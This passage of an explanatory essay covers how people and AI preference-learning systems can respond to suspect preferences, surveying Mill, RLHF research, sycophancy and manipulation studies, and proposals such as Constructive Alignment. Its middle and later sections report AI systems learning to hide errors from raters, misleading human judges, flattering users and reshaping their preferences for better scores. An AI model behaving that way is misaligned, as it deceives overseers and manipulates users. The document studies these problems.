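Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Savage takes, so he thought only the first eleven should matter. The two choices are identical for those eleven, so he reversed his second preference without anyone overruling him. But repeatedly asking someone to reconsider can become pressure. A doctor who at every visit asks a childless woman of 28 to reconsider sterilisation, but never asks a man of her age, isn't trying to find out what she wants.

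The pharmacist could also decline to help. The customer can then go elsewhere, and Mill thought that people who avoid someone whose conduct they dislike are only using their own liberty. But if hers is the only pharmacy in the valley, her refusal comes close to forbidding what the customer wants.

Steering would mean keeping the stronger tablets out of sight, or handing over the weaker ones unless the customer objects. It can be easier to get round than a refusal, so it may seem less intrusive, but unlike a refusal it may work without the customer noticing. Hausman and Welch, whom Infante and colleagues quote, contrast rational persuasion with "shaping", which exploits flaws in how people decide. If the pharmacist says that she always offers the weaker tablets first, much of this objection disappears, and steering may then intrude less than refusing.

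Forbidding a choice is the most intrusive response, and Mill allowed it for a person's own good only in special cases. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

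Each reason for suspecting a preference supports some of these responses and not others:

| Why the preference is suspect | What this supports | What it does not support by itself |
|---|---|---|
| It rests on a false belief | Informing, then asking again | Forbidding, once the person knows the facts |
| It has adapted to limited options | Asking again after offering a real alternative | Declining to help, or forbidding |
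| Someone manipulated the person | Informing the person, and restraining the manipulator | Forbidding the person |
| It comes from an unjust norm | Declining to help, to avoid complicity | Forbidding the norm's victims |
| It changes with the framing | Asking again, or steering openly | Forbidding |
| It aims at harm to others | Declining to help, and forbidding the harmful act | Relying on information alone |

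When someone has manipulated a person's preferences, the best response may be to leave that person alone and act against whoever profits. Mill discussed whether the law should close public gambling houses while letting people gamble at home. He saw considerable force in the argument for protecting people from those who make a living by tempting them, but he wouldn't say whether it was right to punish the keeper and let the gambler go free. Punishing the keeper is easier to justify if he has deceived or conditioned his customers, because he has then wronged them.

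Neither of Mill's arguments protects a wish to hurt someone else. The man who pours chemicals into the river may know best what he enjoys, but the walkers know better than he does how the chemicals affect them. The council can forbid the pouring without stopping him from imagining sick walkers. Laundering his preference out of its calculations intrudes on him even less, since he can go on wanting whatever he likes.

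The more intrusive the response, the more it matters who makes the judgement. A nephew who expects to inherit his aunt's money can reasonably tell her that her financial adviser is a fraud, because she can check the claim, but he shouldn't decide whether she may sign a cheque.

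## How can a system that learns preferences tell that one is suspect?

In preference learning, a system such as a shopping site or chatbot infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words, and then acts on the result. A nephew who doubts his aunt's financial adviser can ask her why she trusts the adviser, but these systems usually have only a record of what people have clicked, bought or rated. They may act on millions of these records before anybody looks at one. If some people want to drink from a river without knowing it is polluted, the system needs a way to detect the mistake.

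### From choices to utilities

The designers start with data on what people chose and a model of how people choose. The system then looks for a utility function that would make those choices likely. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. (AI researchers often call it a reward function.)

The usual model of choice appears in Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*:

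C(a) ∝ e^(α·EU(a))

C(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and EU(a) is the expected utility of that action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we get the probability by dividing the expression by its sum over all available actions. The constant e is about 2.718, so the odds that the person takes the action rise exponentially with its expected utility, while the probability levels off towards 100 per cent. α measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and the larger it is, the closer she comes to always choosing the best.

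Expected utility depends on what she believes:

EU(a) = p(s₁)·U(s₁, a) + p(s₂)·U(s₂, a) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the ways the world might be, p(s₁) is the probability she gives to s₁, and U(s₁, a) is the utility to her of doing a if s₁ is true.

Suppose clean water is worth +10 to a walker, polluted water −50 and not drinking 0. She is 95 per cent sure that the river is clean, so the expected utility of drinking is

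0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = +7

If α is 1, the probability that she drinks is e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁰), or 99.9 per cent. But the river is polluted.

If a system assumed that she knew the water was polluted, the only value that would explain her drinking it 99.9 per cent of the time is +7. The system would conclude that she likes polluted water, and a robot that acted on this conclusion would bring her a glass of it.

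Allowing for her beliefs helps, but observing her at one river isn't enough. If c is the value of clean water to her and d the value of dirty water, the system learns only that 0.95c + 0.05d = 7. Her true values fit this equation, but so do those of someone who values both at 7 and doesn't care about pollution, or someone who values clean water at 5 and dirty water at 45. Suppose the system also sees that she drinks 98.2 per cent of the time at a river she is only 90 per cent sure is clean, which means that 0.9c + 0.1d = 4. Only c = 10 and d = −50 fit both equations. The system can therefore work out how much she dislikes polluted water without ever seeing her knowingly refuse it, as long as it knows how sure she was each time and has enough observations to tell 98.2 per cent from 99.9.

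### Gabriel's three problems

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) listed three problems for AI systems that rely on the preferences people reveal in their behaviour. People prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction, impatience or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about other people's conduct, some of them malicious. Finally, their preferences adapt to deprivation, so a system that satisfies them may entrench discrimination.

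Gabriel also pointed out that people's behaviour is informative only about choices they face. For example, it is little guide to what they would want in an emergency. Similarly, if a woman has never had the chance to choose clean water, her behaviour is little guide to whether she would want it.

Since then, chatbot developers have relied heavily on people's judgements of a system's answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same request and say which is better. The developers fit a model that predicts these judgements, then train the chatbot to produce answers the model scores highly. In another method, constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and an AI system judges answers by them.

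Both methods give developers some control over aims, since developers can tell raters to mark down answers that help someone hurt others, or write a principle against such answers. The methods do less about the other two problems, because a rater can be as ignorant as the walker, and one with low expectations may give top marks to an answer that tells her to put up with too little.

### False beliefs and temptation

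Five years before Gabriel's list, Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together. It models many possible people who differ in what they want, what they believe, how much they discount the future and whether they foresee their own temptations. It then calculates how likely each would be to do what the observed person did.

They tested the program in a small simulated town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one example, someone takes a longer route than necessary to the café. She may be avoiding the donut shops because she knows she would buy donuts if she walked past. Or, if the noodle shop is closed, she may have been heading there, unaware that it was closed, and then settled for the café. The program gives some weight to both explanations. When 40 people wrote their own explanations of a walk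 like this, the three most common kinds were the three the program rated highest.

In another test, the person eats donuts on two walks and goes to the café on one. A program that ignored temptation would infer that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' program, which accounts for temptation, gave a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are right. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human guesses.

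The program could find only the kinds of mistake that its designers had built into it. Later work, such as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), examined whether a system could learn people's biases from data. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers how irrationality can help as well as hinder inferring what people want. The two rivers show how it might help. A perfectly consistent walker would drink every time at both, so her choices would not reveal whether the water was worth 7 or 4 to her. We could tell only because the walker in our example occasionally failed to take the better option.

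### Why behaviour is never enough

The two-river calculation also took the choice rule for granted. Without some such assumption, no amount of observation would be enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They separate what a person wants from her planner, which is whatever turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any set of wants, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from those wants. Here are four explanations of why the walker drinks:

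| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Clean water and good health | Sensibly, but with a false belief about the river |
| Nothing at all | She drinks whatever her wants are |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To do anything except what she does | She always picks what she wants least |

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as we normally would, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would state the explanation. The last three explanations are about as short as possible, because they only redescribe what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible one is probably longer, because it has to include details of what she believes and how she reasons. It also has a counterpart of almost the same length, in which she wants the opposite of everything we thought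 and her planner reverses every want. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether she wants to be well or ill.

Nobody who saw the walker would take the mirror image seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people often judge one another's mistakes in similar ways, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people don't usually want to be ill. Asking the walker is often the best thing to do, but her answer is also behaviour, so we still have to assume that she is sincere and understands herself.

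So a system may still be able to learn what people want, but the proof shows that somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, and that more data can't replace this decision.

A recent result finds a similar limit in raters' comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from ones that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. In his model,

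ℓ = η + β·Δ

where ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first answer, Δ is how much better that answer really is, β is how much attention the rater pays to the difference, and η is any habit that favours one answer regardless, such as liking bullet points.

Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one gives the wrong dose. The correct answer is better by 5, but hardly anyone checks doses, so β is 0.02. With no bias towards either answer, ℓ is 0.1, and about 52.5 per cent of raters choose the correct one. Attentive raters (with β at 1) would produce the same figure for two answers that differed by only 0.1. With a million more ratings, the developers could estimate the percentage more precisely, but they still couldn't tell which case they had. They might find out by drawing the raters' attention to the dose.

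Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose majorities of 52.5 per cent prefer A to B and A to C, while 62 per cent prefer B to C because that difference is easier to see. The standard method gives each answer a single score, and the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. This ranks B first, even though majorities preferred A to both B and C.

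In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, Xing found cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The cycles were too large to be sampling noise, and no single set of scores can represent them. This fits his model, but voters with different tastes could also produce cycles.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The walker finds out about the river when she falls ill, but a rater may never learn what she approved. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only some of what an AI system did and have to guess the rest. It shows that training on their ratings favours whatever looks best to the rater, even when something else would be better.

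In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. If half of all attempts fail, showing errors is worth 0.5 on average and hiding them is worth 0. But a rater who sees no message may think there is a 90 per cent chance that the assistant never tried, an outcome worth 0, and only a 10 per cent chance that it hid a failure. She values the missing message at −0.6, so hiding errors seems to her to be worth (6 − 0.6)/2, or 2.7, on average. Training on her ratings will teach the assistant to hide errors.

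Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". More suspicious raters can cause the opposite fault, "overjustification", in which the assistant wastes effort proving that it did the work. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that at least one of these faults results when partial information leads training away from the best behaviour.

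Lang and colleagues used four simulated cases to test whether a system could correct for what raters can't see. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings fitted more than one set of preferences even after the correction.

Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, using an example from an early experiment. Raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system that knew what the raters believed could treat their praise as praise for grasping. The remaining ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs vary enough from case to case, as the walker's did between the two rivers. But nobody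 has a full list of what raters care about, let alone what they believe about each item. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might supply an approximation, but they have not yet tested this.

A system can also ask people again once they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Another language model gave these ratings. Then 200 recruited participants shopped with one version or the other, for example for an 8K television, and rated the assistant out of 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

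| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64 per cent | 23 per cent |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they didn't reveal that one assistant was misleading people about the products. The second round of ratings did. But it is easy to check afterwards whether a television has 8K resolution, and few of the questions people ask a chatbot have answers that can be checked so easily.

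A better-known experiment is less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long story. In one version, training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, without making the model more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported that the automated judge used in training had never seen the story, and that the model being trained had usually seen too little of it to answer correctly.

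When they supplied the full text, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only this version and didn't repeat the part with human judges. Still, the original experiment now provides little evidence about ordinary training. It better illustrates what Lang and colleagues predicted, because a judge that can't see the story can reward only how convincing an answer sounds.

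*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during a session could systematically distort her judgements. For instance, if tired raters tend to favour short answers, a system with no data on when they were tired will infer that people like short answers.

### What different data can reveal

False beliefs are the easiest fault to detect, because the context of a choice can reveal them. A system may have a record of what the walker could see, whether she passed a warning sign and what she did at other rivers. It can also tell her about the pollution and see whether she still drinks. If she stops, her earlier choice was probably based on a false belief.

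What people ask for is the main evidence of their aims. The man who pours chemicals into the river because he enjoys imagining sick walkers might ask a chatbot what dose would make them vomit. That question reveals much more than his purchase of the chemicals, which farmers also buy. But a nurse or a crime novelist might ask the same question, so the system also needs evidence of what would satisfy the person asking. If the man loses interest when the footpath closes to walkers, he presumably wanted to make people ill.

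A system can also recognise an aim without being able to tell whether it is bad. The neighbours who want to prevent an interracial marriage may say so openly, and the system could record their wish accurately and count it like any other.

Sources are the hardest to detect because the choice rule leaves out the history behind a person's preferences. It predicts what she will do from her present utilities, beliefs and consistency. Rosa lost her wish to be a nurse because her family couldn't afford the training, while a colleague of hers never wanted to be one. If their utilities, beliefs and consistency are now the same, the rule gives them the same probability of taking any option, so no amount of data about their present choices could distinguish them.

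A week on the nursing course might revive Rosa's interest, which would suggest that she had adapted. But it might also give her colleague a new interest. To tell these cases apart, the system would need a record of what Rosa wanted at sixteen and what she could afford. To detect manipulation, it would also need to know who had tried to influence her and how. Most people would be reluctant to let a company keep such a file. A company that already has one may be the least likely to look for manipulation in it if its own advertisements shaped what its customers want.

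An unjust norm leaves even less trace in one person's data. The newsreader who has a face-lift to save her job searches for surgeons in the same way as someone who simply wants to look younger. Evidence of the norm is in the station's record of whom it has fired.

### Who corrects the corrections?

Ratings can mislead even when the rater has no false beliefs. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two other raters to give it 6. If she rates it honestly, the average will be 5. If she gives it 0, the average will be 4, which is closer to what she wants. A system that treated the 0 as her true opinion would wrongly infer that she hated the answer. Using the median would remove her reason to exaggerate, because the median is 6 whether she gives 3 or 0, and nobody would have to guess her true opinion.

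Other corrections do depend on such guesses. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values a correction is supposed to recover exist, much as Infante and colleagues doubted that there is a rational agent inside each of us. They also ask whether correcting feedback might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse that power to discard inconvenient feedback.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof makes this last worry more serious. If any behaviour can be reconciled with any preference by assuming the right pattern of error, then whoever chooses the pattern can make the feedback support whatever they like. Suppose a city asks 100 residents to compare a chatbot's answers about a proposed waste incinerator, and 60 prefer the one that stresses the health risks. The company that runs the chatbot, which has a stake in the incinerator, decides that people exaggerate invisible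 dangers, adjusts the ratings to correct for this, and reports that only 35 "really" prefer that answer.

The company might be right, since people misjudge such risks, but it can check by giving the residents the emissions figures and asking them again. If 60 still give the same answer, their preference wasn't due to not knowing the figures, and the adjustment has counted 25 people who object as consenting.

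## What should a system do about preferences it doubts or has itself shaped?

The company with a stake in the incinerator adjusted the residents' ratings after collecting them. It could instead have used its chatbot to change what the residents preferred. If the chatbot had spent a month reassuring them about emissions, perhaps only 35 of the 100 would still have preferred the answer that stresses the health risks. The company could then have reported the ratings unaltered, and asking the residents again would have confirmed the result.

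A system that learns people's preferences can change them without anyone having planned it, unlike a salesman who deliberately talks a customer into wanting a coat. If developers train the system to score well on satisfying people, its score rises both when it gets better at meeting their existing preferences and when those preferences shift toward what it already provides.

### Which Bob is the judge?

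In the standard model of such a system, a single reward function scores every step the system takes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward function change. In this model, θ stands for a person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can alter θ along with the rest of the world. The same step can therefore score well with one version of a person and badly with another.

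In their example, an app can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now hates the idea and would score each showing at −100. But one showing would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each one at +100. Suppose both versions of Bob score being left alone at 0, and the app makes this choice on each of two evenings. θ₀ is Bob's state at the start, θ₁ is his state after one evening and θ₂ is his state after two.

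| Who scores the evenings | Leave Bob alone twice | Show him conspiracy theories twice | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start (θ₀) | 0 + 0 = 0 | −100 − 100 = −200 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at the end (θ₂) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 | Show him the theories |
| Bob as he is when each evening begins (θ₀, then θ₁) | 0 + 0 = 0 | −100 + 100 = 0 | Neither |

"Satisfy Bob's preferences" could mean any of these. If we add up his satisfaction as he goes along, which looks the fairest method, a third evening of conspiracy theories would add another 100 and break the tie in their favour. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. A system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the average score after it is higher than the best available without it.

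Letting Bob judge at the end is even worse, because he becomes a conspiracy theorist only if the app makes him one, so the app in effect determines who judges it.

Sticking to Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned what he liked, the app will keep him one and steer him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

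We can't tell from the scores alone whether a change in preferences is bad. A boy might score each piano lesson at −100 now and at +100 once he has learned to love playing. His case has the same structure as Bob's, yet most parents would arrange the lessons. As with Rosa, who lost her wish to be a nurse, we also need to know how the change came about.

Developers might try to limit how far ahead the system plans. If the app considers only two evenings, it gains nothing by converting Bob. But some harmful influence works immediately. Clickbait gets attention today and loses the app its users' trust later, so a system that plans only for the short term will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

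They think existing systems resemble rows of the table. A recommender that maximises clicks over time adds up satisfaction as it goes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to letting Bob judge at the end, because raters score an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

### Flattery and its effects

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on requests for advice and on accounts of bad behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

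They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people talked to either a sycophantic AI or a franker one about a real quarrel they had had. On a seven-point scale, those who got the sycophantic AI felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Nobody had established who was to blame in these quarrels, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and flattery made them feel 1.5 to 2.1 points more in the right.

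Everyone in these experiments read an AI reply of one kind or the other, so the results don't show that people would judge better without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison with no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on matters such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

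A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't push them measurably further apart than having no chatbot. So the two studies are compatible, since flattery seems to make advice worse, but people can still learn something they hadn't thought of from slanted advice. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made participants slightly more accurate.

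Testing whether people come to rely on a flatterer takes more than one conversation. The longest of five studies in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest used none. People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among users of the sycophantic AI than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

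These effects are small, but the shift towards taking problems to the AI is a change in what people want. If developers scored the system by how often users came back, this change would raise its score.

### Do people prefer the worse adviser?

In several of these experiments, people preferred the AI that served them worse. In a preprint of the quarrel study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI tended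 to praise its objective advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to make versions of one model more objective or more sycophantic. They tested each version on questions where a user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the version without special instructions 60 per cent, and the most sycophantic 9 per cent. Then 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version had lower average ratings than the one without special instructions for both satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

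The people who gave these ratings had not seen the accuracy test, and they may have rated the objective version lower because it sounded colder. In a companion study, 198 people got feedback on their emails from the different versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably. The experiment shows that a version can be more reliable under pressure and still get lower ratings, but not that anyone knowingly prefers false answers.

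People also seem to like flattery only up to a point. They rated Naveed and Fain's more sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, and they found Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Training on ratings may therefore not make chatbots ever more flattering, but it could still favour the usual amount of flattery over plain speaking.

### Persuasion on purpose

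A chatbot can also be instructed to change people's minds. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied this at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some chatted with a Gemini model that argued for one side of a question about public policy, money or health, while others read cards that favoured one side.

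On public policy, the chats strengthened people's beliefs more often than the cards did, and made people more likely to agree to sign a petition. In the financial task, the chats reversed more people's choices between a safe fund and a risky one, and led more people to stake a bonus on their choice. Participants believed the bonus was real money. The health results were mixed, and one version of the chatbot strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

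One group's chatbot had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another group's chatbot had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. In the policy chats, such tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of the first chatbot's responses and 8.8 per cent of the second's, yet the two didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions. A company that checked its chatbot only for manipulative phrases could therefore miss much of its influence. The experiment is evidence of what a model can do when told to persuade, not of how it responds to ordinary requests.

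### What people would endorse on reflection

Perhaps a system should do what Bob would endorse on reflection, regardless of which version of him is speaking. Carroll and colleagues describe this as giving one reward function a privileged status. They include in this category both correcting people's biases and a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, roughly that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought things through.

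This approach makes sense for mistakes about facts, such as the walker's belief that the river is clean. It works less well for Bob, because reflection has to start from existing beliefs. A conspiracy theorist who spends a week thinking carefully, with the app suggesting things to read, may end up more certain. Someone also has to choose whose reflection counts, as with Paul the artist and Paul the banker. Even if they choose well, the system's influence could still be harmful, since Derek might endorse his ambition on reflection and still hate being a poet.

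Carroll and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule, under which the system acts only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule protects Bob, but it would also forbid the piano lessons. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many cases it would permit only inaction.

Their example of Alice suggests that why a preference changed may matter more than whether it belongs to her earlier or later self. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. If her doctor has since given her good news, the assistant should place the order. But suppose the assistant has spent weeks soothing her worries because calmer users give higher ratings. Its developers can't then defend the soothing by citing her new wish,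 just as jailers can't defend imprisonment by citing a prisoner's contentment. The assistant should at least remind her what she first asked for and why before ordering the food.

### Norms for an assistant

A good human assistant would probably do much the same without any theory of Alice's reward function, because good assistants remember what people asked them to do last week. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant because they change and depend on context. AI systems should instead follow "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A tutoring system and a shopping site would have different standards, and neither would try to maximise anyone's satisfaction.

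Norms have the advantage that they can cover how a system treats people as well as what it gives them. A norm against soothing Alice to get better ratings would apply whether or not she ended up glad. Norms can also protect third parties, so an assistant could refuse to help the man who poisons the river, even though he has thought his plan through.

But many roles might fit Alice's assistant. A personal trainer would hold her to her earlier request and a waiter would bring the food, so what the assistant should do depends on which it resembles. A more serious objection is that people can agree to bad norms. Sen argued that women who attach little value to their own well-being may accept an unfair share of their household's resources, and they might accept an unfair share of an AI system's help too. If deprivation has shaped what people expect, it will also shape the standards they negotiate.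 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that only a fair agreement counts. But to tell whether an agreement is fair, we need to know which of the parties' expectations are suspect, which is the problem the agreement was supposed to solve.

### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose limits on how. A system would try to improve a person's well-being under five constraints:

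- Coherence: it shouldn't set her short-term wants against her goals and values.
- Endorsement: looking back, she shouldn't reject what happened.
- Bounded influence: it shouldn't move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Accuracy: it shouldn't make her factual beliefs worse.
- Empowerment: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

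Bob's case shows why they need more than one constraint. Their test of endorsement uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so Bob would pass it as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues had already objected to judging by those later preferences. But two other constraints would stop the app, because it would have worsened Bob's beliefs and changed his preferences a lot.

The limit on influence is the most distinctive part of the proposal, and the hardest to get right. Let Δ(t) be the distance on day t between the preferences we expect a person to have with the system and those we would expect under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Kanwal and Tran cap Δ(t) on each day and also require that the total stay within a budget B:

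Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose we measure Bob's liking for gardening from 0 to 100, and the formula allows a change of at most 20 points on any day and 300 points in total. If an app makes him like gardening one point more for a year, the daily changes add up to 365 points, which is over the limit. A ten-point increase that disappears after 30 days adds up to 300 and is allowed. The formula therefore penalizes lasting changes heavily, even slight and welcome ones. It also compares expected preferences, so it could miss an app that was equally likely to make Bob a fanatic for either of two political parties, because his expected position might stay in the middle.

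The baseline raises a deeper problem. Without intervention, the women in Andhra Pradesh who had never known a reliable supply of clean water would still not have asked for one. A chatbot that told them what other villages had would shift their preferences a good deal, and the limit would penalize that shift. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. The constraint on empowerment might help, but only if the system is unsure what the women want, and people who have thoroughly adapted may give it no reason for doubt.

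Measuring influence against a baseline is worthwhile, even if it can't show which influence is bad. Ibrahim and colleagues compared users of different AIs and found a shift in where people took their problems. The developers of a sycophantic chatbot would not have found this shift by asking their own users whether they were satisfied.

### What a published rule can cover

Some companies publish rules for their models, such as the Model Spec from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues for making such rules public because people need to understand how AI is treating them so that they can question it. Questioning a company's rules goes some way towards what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, but it falls short of negotiating them.

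OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an update in early 2025, promised users freedom to explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails to "reduce the risk of real harm". OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. The guardrails concern what a request might lead to. The commitment to freedom protects people's claim to run their own lives even when their preferences are suspect, but it doesn't address any of the grounds for suspecting them.

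| Approach | Harmful aim | Objectionable source | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | Fails if the person still endorses the cruelty | Fails if the influence also changed how the person reflects | Corrects it |
| Agreed norms for the system's role | Can forbid helping | Can forbid manipulation, but the norms may reflect deprivation | Can require the system to inform people |
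| Constructive Alignment | None of the five constraints covers harm to others | Limits the system's own influence, but may protect what deprivation produced | Keeps the system from adding errors |
| Freedom with guardrails against real harm | Can block harmful requests | Covers it only if the influence counts as harm | Covers it only if the mistake would lead to harm |

The approaches cover false beliefs best, and none of them deals directly with a desire that comes from an unjust norm. The newsreader who wants a face-lift to keep her job would endorse her decision on reflection. She has no false beliefs, no chatbot gave her the idea, and helping her find a surgeon does her no obvious harm. A surgeon who does a few such operations a year can reasonably doubt that they affect the norm much. A company whose chatbot advises millions of people about their faces has less reason to doubt its effect.
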